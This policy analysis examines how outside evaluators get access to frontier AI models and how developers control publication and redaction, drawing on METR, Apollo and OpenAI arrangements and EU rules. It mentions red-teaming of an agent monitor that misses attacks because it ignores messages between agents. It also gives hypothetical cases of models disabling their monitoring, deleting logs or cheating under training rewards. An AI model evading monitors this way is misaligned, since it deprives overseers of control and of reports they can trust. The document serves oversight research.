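De facto white-box access relies on a remote environment that returns only approved results to the evaluator. This protects the weights and can also keep the evaluator from seeing personal data. One way to strengthen this protection is to use a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that hides its contents even from the people who run the machine. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* calls this the most promising technical way to keep sensitive inputs private, but in 2025 it was still unknown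 whether it would work for models with billions of parameters. Computing on encrypted data was much further from practical use.

How much a protection weakens an evaluation depends on how the developer alters the results before releasing them. A developer might use *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that nobody can work out individual records from the totals. If a test finds three dangerous answers in 3,000, and the noise typically moves each count up or down by five, the evaluator can't tell three dangerous answers from none. The same noise would hardly affect a count of 2,820 refusals. The evaluator should therefore find out how much noise the developer plans to add before choosing a test.

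Remote work also makes it harder for the evaluator to know which model she is testing. A *cryptographic hash*, a short string calculated from a file's contents, can show that nobody has swapped the model between two tests, but only if she can verify the hash without relying on the developer.

Logging records who opened which files and what they asked the model. It helps people notice and trace a leak, though it doesn't prevent one, and an honest evaluator can use the logs to show what she did. However, the developer also sees her test questions. It could train a later model on them, even by accident, or work out what she suspects before she is ready to report it. A sensible compromise is to show the logs to security staff but not to the teams that train and test the model.

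### METR's security incidents

Logs also don't help if nobody notices that something is wrong, as METR found in 2026. Its *Update on Security at METR*, published on 31 August, describes two attacks on its systems.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the server's software, most of which an AI had written, silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its API key, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost METR about $600,000 if the developer had not provided the credits for free.

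METR's evaluations use so much computing that a large increase didn't stand out, and its staff were used to seeing error messages about usage limits. Nobody was paying a bill that might have revealed the increase, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Developers could also struggle to spot a thief using an evaluator's account, because heavy and unusual use is normal for an evaluator.

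The key gave access only to public models. METR keeps sensitive material, such as hidden chains of thought and unreleased models, behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to it. The barriers seem to have limited the damage from a bad mistake.

They worked less well in May. After a tip-off, METR watched attackers probe its public systems, try to log in with stolen passwords and try to trick its staff. The attackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to leading models. At about the same time, METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. The database behind it was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had put data from sensitive models there by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tested that part of the site in passing, but METR found no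 sign that they had discovered the bug.

METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. It has an interest in reassuring the developers who give it access, and several of them saw the post before publication and suggested minor changes in wording. But a security company, Calif, checked METR's findings on the March theft, and the post included some embarrassing details, such as that METR had taken the faulty service down early in the May attack and then put it back online without noticing the bug. Since then, METR has hired a head of security, moved its public websites onto separate systems, and tightened its rules on using personal machines for work.

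METR already had fairly strict rules, which it described in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) in February, a month before the theft. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its replies. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry or a bet on a prediction market.

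These rules also have drawbacks. If only three people can see a model's replies, the colleague best able to notice an error may not be one of them. METR also warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because outsiders can draw conclusions from that. That caution makes sense in conversation, but a published evaluation often has to state what the evaluator didn't see, so the evaluator needs the developer's agreement to disclose it.

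Evaluators are clearly targets, especially those that work with several developers, so developers are right to ask about security before they grant access. But METR's experience supports using expiring keys, spending alerts and separate systems more than it supports refusing access, because these measures would have dealt with most of what went wrong.

### How much secrecy is justified

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the developers' position and describes practice among the forum's members. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and protecting training data and weights. It also warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests exactly, because these depend on trade secrets or on systems that a company can't share securely. Detailed documents about safeguards also need careful handling, since they could help someone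 defeat those safeguards.

Evaluators reply that they often need the guarded material to judge risk. METR drew on such material for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Apollo Research needs it to assess OpenAI's training. The forum partly accepts this, since it says reviewing a developer's whole safety argument requires comprehensive documentation.

Giving evaluators the minimum necessary access is a reasonable principle, but the evaluator needs a say in what is necessary. If the developer decides alone, it can withhold an inconvenient record and call it unnecessary. Developers have the strongest case for withholding weights, because a theft could not be undone and few claims require an evaluator to hold a copy. Their case is much weaker for incident records and internal test results. Some of these contain real secrets, but many would embarrass the company more than they would help a competitor.

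When a developer refuses a request, the evaluator can ask which of the four harms it fears and why none of the usual protections would be enough. For example, a company that won't hand over its training data could still run the evaluator's search itself and share the matches with personal details removed. The first recommendation on RUSI's web page for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

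Anthropic did something like this with its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It removed some passages from the public version but gave METR the unredacted report, along with other material. METR (2026) reviewed the full version in March, covered the redactions in its review, and judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. Competitors and the public never saw the removed passages, but the public got the opinion of outsiders who had.

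## Agreeing who controls publication and redaction

Evaluators who see confidential material usually give the developer some say over what they publish. Both sides should agree on how much say before the work starts. Once an evaluator has found something embarrassing, the developer has a strong reason to want stricter terms, and the evaluator can't easily abandon months of work.

### From full approval to no veto

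Suppose an evaluator attacks the system that a developer uses to monitor its AI agents, and writes, "The monitor missed 31 of our 100 attacks, mostly because it doesn't read the messages that agents send each other." How much of this sentence reaches the public depends on the evaluator's agreement with the developer.

The developer has the most control if the whole report needs its approval. It can then cut a sentence, ask for a milder one or prevent publication. In August 2025, METR opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR added that this wasn't true of any other report on its website.

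Under a slightly looser agreement, the developer can remove confidential passages but can't block the report, and the evaluator isn't allowed to mention the removals. The published sentence might then be "The monitor missed some of our attacks", and readers wouldn't know that the evaluator had a figure and an explanation.

If the evaluator may disclose redactions, she can write that the monitor missed 31 of 100 attacks and that the developer removed the explanation of why. If she may also dispute them publicly, she can add that the explanation is not a trade secret and that readers need it to judge how serious the problem is. A developer that expects a public dispute has some incentive to redact less.

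The evaluator has the most freedom when the developer has no veto over her findings, although the developer can usually still redact supporting details. The agreement therefore has to say what counts as a finding. For example, suppose an evaluator discovers that a monitor missed 31 attacks. If the agreement treats only the conclusion that the monitor has weaknesses as a finding, and the number as supporting detail, the developer can redact the number without breaking the agreement.

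| Term | What readers can infer from a published report | What readers can infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole report | The developer was willing to let the public read it. Criticism in it is credible, but a lack of criticism means little. | Nothing. The developer may have stopped a report, or nobody may have started one. |
| Redaction that the evaluator may not mention | The remaining passages are probably sound, but important ones may be missing. | The developer may have removed any topic that the report skips. |
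| Redaction that the evaluator may disclose | Readers know that something is missing, and perhaps what kind of thing. | If she mentions no redactions, there were probably none that she thought important. |
| Redaction that she may disclose and dispute | Readers also learn whether she thinks the removal was justified. | If she doesn't object, she either accepted the redactions or chose not to fight over them. |
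| No veto over findings | The conclusions are her own, even if some of the evidence is missing. | If a promised report doesn't appear, the cause is probably a delay or her own decision. |

### Selective publication

When developers can stop reports, the published ones can also make them look better than they are, even if each report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reports, 12 favourable and eight unfavourable, and developers stop six of the unfavourable ones. Of the 14 reports the public sees, 12 (86%) are favourable, compared with 60% of all 20.

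More generally, let *p* be the share of all reviews that are favourable. Let *r* be the chance that an unfavourable review gets published, divided by the same chance for a favourable one. The favourable share among the published reviews is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

In the example, *p* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.25. If *r* were 1, the formula would give *p*, so secrecy that affects good and bad reviews equally doesn't distort the published results. But readers don't know *r*, and often don't know how many reviews began. Distortion can also arise without a formal veto, because a developer can withdraw from a review halfway through, and an evaluator who fears this may soften her draft.

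Announcing a review in advance lets outsiders notice if no report appears. OpenAI and Apollo Research announced theirs in November 2026, and Apollo promised two reports. But Apollo didn't say when the work would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, so outsiders can't tell when a report is late.

Evaluations that need no cooperation from the developer avoid the problem. METR's index page, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, labels each model report "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The labels don't show who controlled publication, though. The GPT-5 report, which OpenAI had to approve, has the same "Partnership" label as reports that needed no approval.

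### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR tried an arrangement between full approval and full independence for its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026. METR describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
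3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. Until it approved any of them, it could leave without the public finding out.
4. METR wrote a single public report on all four companies, which none of them had a right to approve.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

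METR calls not needing company approval a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for review. It also says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

The right to leave silently is the largest gap. The private report came before the approval of facts, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay. The incentive to leave would have been strongest for companies with the most to hide. Readers can't tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth started and dropped out, or how much the possibility of a departure influenced what METR wrote. But the companies might not have joined without that right, and METR says it offered it partly because its work depends on good relationships with them.

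METR also let companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. To tell readers how much this mattered, it put a *redaction summary statement* at the top of the report, saying that no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. If a company had removed something crucial, METR would have had to qualify the statement or add a note in the text.

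A statement like this is useful, but readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement of what was important. METR admits that its judgement was subjective, and that it added no note when the companies removed several interesting details supporting its key claims. Suppose an evaluator concludes from five incidents that a company's monitoring is weak, and the company removes three of them. The evaluator may still believe the conclusion and can honestly give a clean statement. A reader who would have found the three missing incidents more alarming than the evaluator did cannot know about them.

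METR also admits to choices that no redaction statement would cover, because METR made them itself. It had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which a regulator or a worried employee might want. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. That would be harmless if METR also left out equally weak flattering claims, but it doesn't say whether it did.

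METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for admitting these problems, which few readers could have discovered themselves. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Its index page lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

### Two investigations at OpenAI

That summer, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI under two sets of publication terms at almost the same time. One project was the three-week search for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had.

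OpenAI had a good reason to keep the full report private, since a detailed list of ways to evade a monitor could help someone evade it. But that reason doesn't justify hiding the existence of redactions, because knowing that OpenAI had removed two paragraphs wouldn't help anyone evade the monitor. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future work.

The exercise ended on 11 August, and the evaluators described it publicly on 22 October, more than ten weeks later. The delay may have had an innocent cause, such as the time needed to fix the weaknesses, but an agreement should still include a publication deadline, because a long enough delay can be almost as effective as a veto. OpenAI had begun expanding the monitoring system before the exercise ended, so by October the public was reading about an older version.

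In the other project, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report, but METR and Redwood could tell readers about the redactions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

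Changes of emphasis can affect a reader's impression without removing any facts. "The monitor missed 31 of 100 attacks" sounds worse than "the monitor caught 69 of 100 attacks", though both contain the same information. METR and Redwood also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and said this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Readers should treat the report's tone as partly the product of a negotiation, but it would be unfair to dismiss the report as OpenAI's version of events, because it still disclosed serious problems and its own limits.

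### The October negotiations

In September, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators could publish "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed to "editorial independence". Neither phrase specifies who decides what is confidential.

Reuters reported in October that the companies' private position had been stricter. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

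The companies' reason was that they worried findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working on their premises could take what they learned to a rival. The proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

A developer may worry that an evaluator will tell a competitor about a training method, or that the public report will reveal it. Editorial control addresses only the second worry, because an evaluator can tell a competitor without publishing anything. Confidentiality agreements and limits on working for competing developers at the same time are better protection against the first. To keep secrets out of the report, a developer needs a right to redact them, which is much narrower than a right to approve every sentence.

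Evaluators object that the same material is often both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, how a company rewards its model during training may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model cheats. Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In September, evaluators had published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it.

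Anthropic said that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

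OpenAI's distinction between approving a report and redacting it is real, but how much it matters depends on the contract. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If such a contract also treats everything an evaluator learns inside the company as confidential, the developer has almost as much control as if it had to approve the whole report.

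### The terms that followed

The table compares the publication terms of Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's four pilots with those of the summer's investigations at OpenAI. A dash means that the point is unclear from published accounts.

| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Yes for the full report, since they agreed to publish only a summary | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
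| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | — | Non-public information | That OpenAI made redactions, and whether other important material went |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Potentially anything, as a condition of approval | — |
| Anthropic, middle tier | No | Some information | Can challenge removals publicly |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | No | Narrow categories of information | Can describe and challenge removals publicly |
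| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not the conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence | How removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Confidential information | Under OpenAI's standard practice, whether there were major removals |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. UA.News reports that Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as architecture. Narrow categories make abuse easier to spot. If Anthropic removed a paragraph about an agent deleting its logs and labeled it architecture, METR could say publicly that the label looked wrong without revealing the paragraph.

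Anthropic's lowest tier is close to the old GPT-5 arrangement. A new evaluator could misunderstand what it sees, so Anthropic is right to want to comment before publication. But a right to comment would be enough to correct mistakes, whereas a right of approval also lets the company block an accurate report. It also isn't clear how an evaluator stops being new. SecureBio was still in the lowest tier after publishing a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, though Reuters reports that its publication rights may widen after the current review.

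Anthropic also tried a middle way in a project on how people use Claude, in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* says the company's contractual review rights covered only user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, confidential information, and accuracy. Accuracy is the riskiest of these, because a company can describe a disagreement about interpretation as an error. An agreement can limit this risk by letting the evaluator decide whether to correct any errors the developer points out.

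OpenAI can redact a much broader category of information in its pilots. Its assessors can publish after it redacts confidential information, according to NPR's report, and most of what they see inside the company is presumably confidential. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public shouldn't infer much if Goodfire doesn't mention a problem.

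### Apollo's right to explain the limits

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms of the four. They include *meta-transparency*, the evaluator's right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its own work. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers OpenAI's consent to this essential.

In a thread quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says its two reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

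Suppose Apollo finds that a model tried to switch off its monitoring during internal use, and OpenAI removes the transcripts from the report. Apollo can still publish the finding and tell readers that it saw evidence they can't see, so they have to rely on its judgement. This is far better than not telling readers that evidence is missing. But they still can't check whether the model was trying to escape monitoring or had made a clumsy mistake.

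The ban on removing findings just because they are unfavourable will be hard to enforce. A transcript of a model attacking its own safeguards is likely to be embarrassing and confidential, so OpenAI could nearly always give an acceptable reason for removing it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of each removal is probably the stronger protection, because Apollo can use it without proving OpenAI's motive.

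### When OpenAI declines to attest

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI provides a formal *attestation*, a statement that the information is true, or Apollo establishes the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule has some merit, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of what happened, and an attestation makes the company responsible for the answer. But the rule also gives OpenAI a good deal of power over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

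For example, imagine that an engineer tells Apollo that, for two weeks in August, a training run rewarded agents for completing tasks even when they had disabled their monitoring. This would be strong evidence against the claim that training didn't encourage subversion. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to it, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **OpenAI attests.** Apollo can publish the fact and say that OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo still hasn't seen the evidence, but OpenAI would have to answer for a false statement.
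- **OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the reward settings in the training records.** Apollo can publish this as its own finding. OpenAI may still ask it to remove confidential details, such as the exact settings.
- **OpenAI declines, and the records don't settle the matter.** Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It can say that OpenAI declined an attestation relevant to training incentives, and that it therefore can't confirm that the August run was free of rewards for subversion.

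In the last case, much depends on how precisely Apollo may describe its request. Readers would learn very little from "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about training", while "OpenAI declined to attest that agents were rewarded after disabling their monitoring" would come close to publishing the engineer's account. The terms Mowshowitz quotes don't specify how much detail Apollo may give. Apollo could try asking OpenAI to attest to the opposite, that no run in August rewarded such behaviour. A refusal would then be informative without repeating what the engineer said, although OpenAI might object that the question itself came from him.

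OpenAI may refuse an attestation because the engineer was wrong or because it couldn't check in time, so a refusal doesn't prove that it is hiding something. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes forbid redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but they don't apply the same condition to attestations, so OpenAI might also refuse because a fact is embarrassing. Apollo could help readers judge by publishing the number of requests and refusals. One refusal in 30 requests is probably due to a misunderstanding or a real secret, while 12 would suggest that OpenAI was using the rule to withhold embarrassing facts.

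Asking for an attestation can also expose the employee who gave Apollo the information. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, so if only three of them worked on the August run, OpenAI could easily guess who mentioned it. After the October dismissals, an engineer might well decide not to risk being identified. Apollo could reduce the risk by submitting its requests in batches that mix what it heard from staff with what it read in documents.

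## What laws and codes require

Apollo has access under a contract that OpenAI was free to refuse, and almost every other arrangement so far works the same way. A law or code could instead give outsiders a right to access. To find out whether it does, an evaluator needs to check whether the text requires the developer to give outsiders access, what the developer must show them, how long the access must last, and what anyone must publish about it. A rule that calls for "independent evaluation" may settle only the first of these.

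### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

The EU has the most detailed rules on evaluators' access. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies don't have to follow the Code and can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that the duties would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

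With two exceptions, a company that signs the Code commits to having qualified outsiders test each new model for systemic risks before it goes on the market. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The exception applies to one risk at a time. If a developer releases a cheaper version of its best model that is no better at biology but is better at finding software flaws, the developer may not need outside biologists, but it still needs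 outside cybersecurity evaluators.

This exception should rarely cover a company's new flagship, since flagships usually score higher than their predecessors. But the earlier model can be one that was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, so the comparison may rest on a model that no outsider tested to the Code's standard.

The second exception is for a company that looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, a real shortage is plausible. But evaluators might also turn a company down because its terms are bad, and the exception doesn't require the company to have offered reasonable ones. The Code does state that it should be interpreted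 in light of its purpose, so a company that drove evaluators away with a gag clause would have a weak case.

Evaluators must have relevant expertise and adequate security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need. They must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. The definition sets no threshold for financial dependence. Faculty, whose parent company Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools, could argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic, and a critic could reasonably disagree.

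### What evaluators must get

People often summarise the Code as requiring "appropriate" access. Its wording is slightly different: signatories must give external evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The details come from the rules for the company's own testing teams, which also apply to outsiders:

- **Access to the model** includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw output scores and chains of thought, along with the version that has the fewest safeguards.
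- **Information** includes the model's specification and system prompt (its standing instructions), relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- **Time** must be enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.
- **Other resources** include computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can fix bugs or find refusals that lower the scores.

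The access a company must give evaluators depends largely on the words "as appropriate." The European Commission's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company therefore can't refuse to share gradients just because it would rather not, but it can argue that a particular test doesn't need them. If the evaluator disagrees, the appendix on external evaluations provides no procedure for settling the dispute.

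The Code is also unclear about whether "as appropriate" applies to the version with the fewest safeguards or only to the internals listed before it. A biologist who wants that version can argue that it is the default. A developer can reply that the qualification covers the whole list. The developer can add that access must not weaken its protection of the weights against insiders, because the Code makes the duty to provide access subject to that protection.

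The suggested minimum of 20 days is an example, so a company can justify a shorter period for a simple test. The four business days that SecureBio got with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of that minimum, would be much harder to justify.

Before release, signatories to the Code also may not undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. A developer that logs everything for security reasons therefore needs to raise this with the evaluator before testing starts.

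### Access after release

Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. These evaluators get the most capable version on sale, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought from both. The company can provide access through an API, on its premises, on its own hardware, or by publishing the weights. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here.

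These terms are firmer in one respect than those for testing before release, because the Code lists the model version with safeguards off and the chains of thought without the qualifier "as appropriate". But it doesn't say how many evaluators are adequate or how long they keep access. Companies choose the evaluators under criteria they write and publish themselves.

Signatories also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test a released model and publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing customer data. Evaluators must follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, but that procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for example because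 publication would materially increase the risk. The limit wouldn't have covered METR and Redwood's delayed account of OpenAI's monitoring, because that monitoring is an internal system and not a model on sale, but it shows that a fixed deadline is practical.

The Code provides less for evaluators who need access to records or staff. After a serious incident, the developer must investigate the causes and report to the *AI Office*, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the developer learning that the model was involved. The developer conducts the investigation itself, so the Code would not have given METR a right to examine the attack on Hugging Face.

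The Code also lists not retaliating against staff as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but it refers to staff who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities. It may not cover an engineer who talks privately to an evaluator.

### What reaches the regulator and the public

Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a *Model Report* for the AI Office. The report must describe the access and resources that the external evaluators received, unless the evaluators send those details to the AI Office themselves. It must also explain why the signatory chose these evaluators, or why it used none, and whether their findings affected the decision to release the model. The signatory must attach any reports the evaluators wrote, as far as confidentiality obligations and the evaluators' control over their own findings allow.

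The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company should normally submit it by the day the model is released. A company acting in good faith can submit it up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report, which must give the reasons for going ahead with the release but need not describe the evaluators' access. The AI Office may therefore not learn until three weeks after release that, for example, an evaluator had only four days to test the model.

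The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and the safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to mention evaluators' access. A company could comply by publishing "external experts found no serious risk" while telling only the AI Office that the experts never had a version of the model with its safeguards turned off. This seems like the easiest fault in the Code to fix, because the company has already written the description of access and most of it would reveal nothing useful to a competitor.

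### Matching access levels to the Code

The Code's definition of "appropriate" allows for best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues matched these to their three access levels, which range from black-box testing with little information to white-box testing with a great deal.

| Term in the Code | What it means there | Proposed level | Main reason for the match |
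|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Methods that developers accept as the best for assessing and reducing risk | AL1 | Black-box testing before release already seemed to be accepted practice |
| State of the art | The forefront of research and practice, beyond best practice | AL2 | Developers had previously offered fine-tuning, output probabilities and some control over sampling |
| More innovative | Beyond the state of the art | AL3 | No outsider had yet tried white-box access on a closed model |

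The Code contains no access levels, so the match is their proposal. They present it as their view, based only on public information about what companies had provided, and acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. Some steps are inferences. For example, they reason that because evaluators must get safeguards-off models and chains of thought after release, evaluators probably need them before release too. That is sensible because the security risks are similar, but a company could point out that the two sets of rules are worded differently.

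Charnock and colleagues call AL1 the minimum appropriate level for frontier models, and suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. The Code seems to require more for a model that poses serious risks. Its opening principles state that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. External tests must also use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out the model's abilities, and the Code's example is fine-tuning, which AL1 doesn't include. So an evaluator testing a much more capable model has a decent argument that AL1 isn't enough. Charnock and colleagues also warn that even state-of-the-art methods don't guarantee compliance.

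The match will also go out of date, because "state of the art" depends on what is possible at the time. It was made in January 2026, before METR had office space at Anthropic and before OpenAI promised Apollo unreleased checkpoints and training data. A developer that cites AL2 in 2027 as the most anyone could expect may be relying on an outdated comparison.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

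The AI Act's provision on evaluations, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the information it has requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access, and a company that refuses faces a fine. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A regulation with the details followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

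The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows much deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the weights, and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can set minimum connection speeds so that slow access doesn't spoil the tests. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

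The access can include everything the company's employees have, and more, so in the Hugging Face case the Commission could at least have asked for the encrypted model that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use. But these rules concern access to the model. They don't mention reading the company's internal chat or interviewing its engineers, so "employee-level" here probably means something narrower than Altman's pledge suggested.

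Each decision must set a deadline for the company to open access, but the rules don't set a minimum period of access. If the company has until 1 March to provide the weights, the evaluators can't tell from that deadline alone whether they can keep working until April. The Commission can and should specify how long access lasts in the conditions it attaches to the decision.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This is a good safeguard against conflicts of interest, but it could count against the most experienced organisations, such as METR. The rule doesn't automatically exclude experts with such contracts, and the Commission can also choose from the Act's scientific panel.

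None of this gives METR or SecureBio a right to test a model on their own initiative. Article 92 also doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds. How useful the power is will depend on how often the Commission uses it. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code were already worried about staffing. They supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of their statement.

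### Voluntary arrangements and American law

The American and British government institutes test models by agreement with the developers, which can work well. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic told both institutes how their safeguards were built and where they had known weaknesses, and shared the scores that the safety classifiers assigned to messages. The companies also provided several versions of the classifiers so that testers could look for weaknesses more precisely. Few private evaluators have had as much help testing safeguards.

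A developer can give evaluators generous access to one model and not to the next. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an evaluator can't use it to compel a developer to grant access.

American states have begun to regulate AI developers through laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anyone relying on a state law should check whether its current text includes an explicit right of access, because a law could, for example, require a developer to report whether outsiders tested a model without requiring it to let them do so.

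### The four answers compared

The table covers the European rules and the agreements with government institutes. It leaves out the state laws and the White House accord.

| Instrument | Must outsiders be let in? | To what? | For how long? | What must be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, before release | Yes, if the company has signed, with two exceptions | "Adequate" access, with internals "as appropriate" | Usually at least 20 business days | At most a summary, which can omit the evaluators' access |
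| EU Code, after release | Yes, if the company has signed, unless the model is similarly safe | The most capable version, the one with the fewest safeguards, and their chains of thought | No set period | No required report on access, but the company can normally delay evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | Yes, when the Commission formally requests access | Whatever suits the evaluation, including weights and source code | No minimum period | Article 92 requires nothing |
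| Agreements with the US and British institutes | No | Whatever the developer agrees to | As agreed | As agreed |

The European rules are much stronger on access than on public disclosure, so a regulator may learn exactly what an evaluator saw while customers and other researchers learn almost nothing. The Code's terms "adequate" and "appropriate" are also vague enough that a developer and an evaluator could disagree about them in good faith, with little time to resolve the disagreement before a release.

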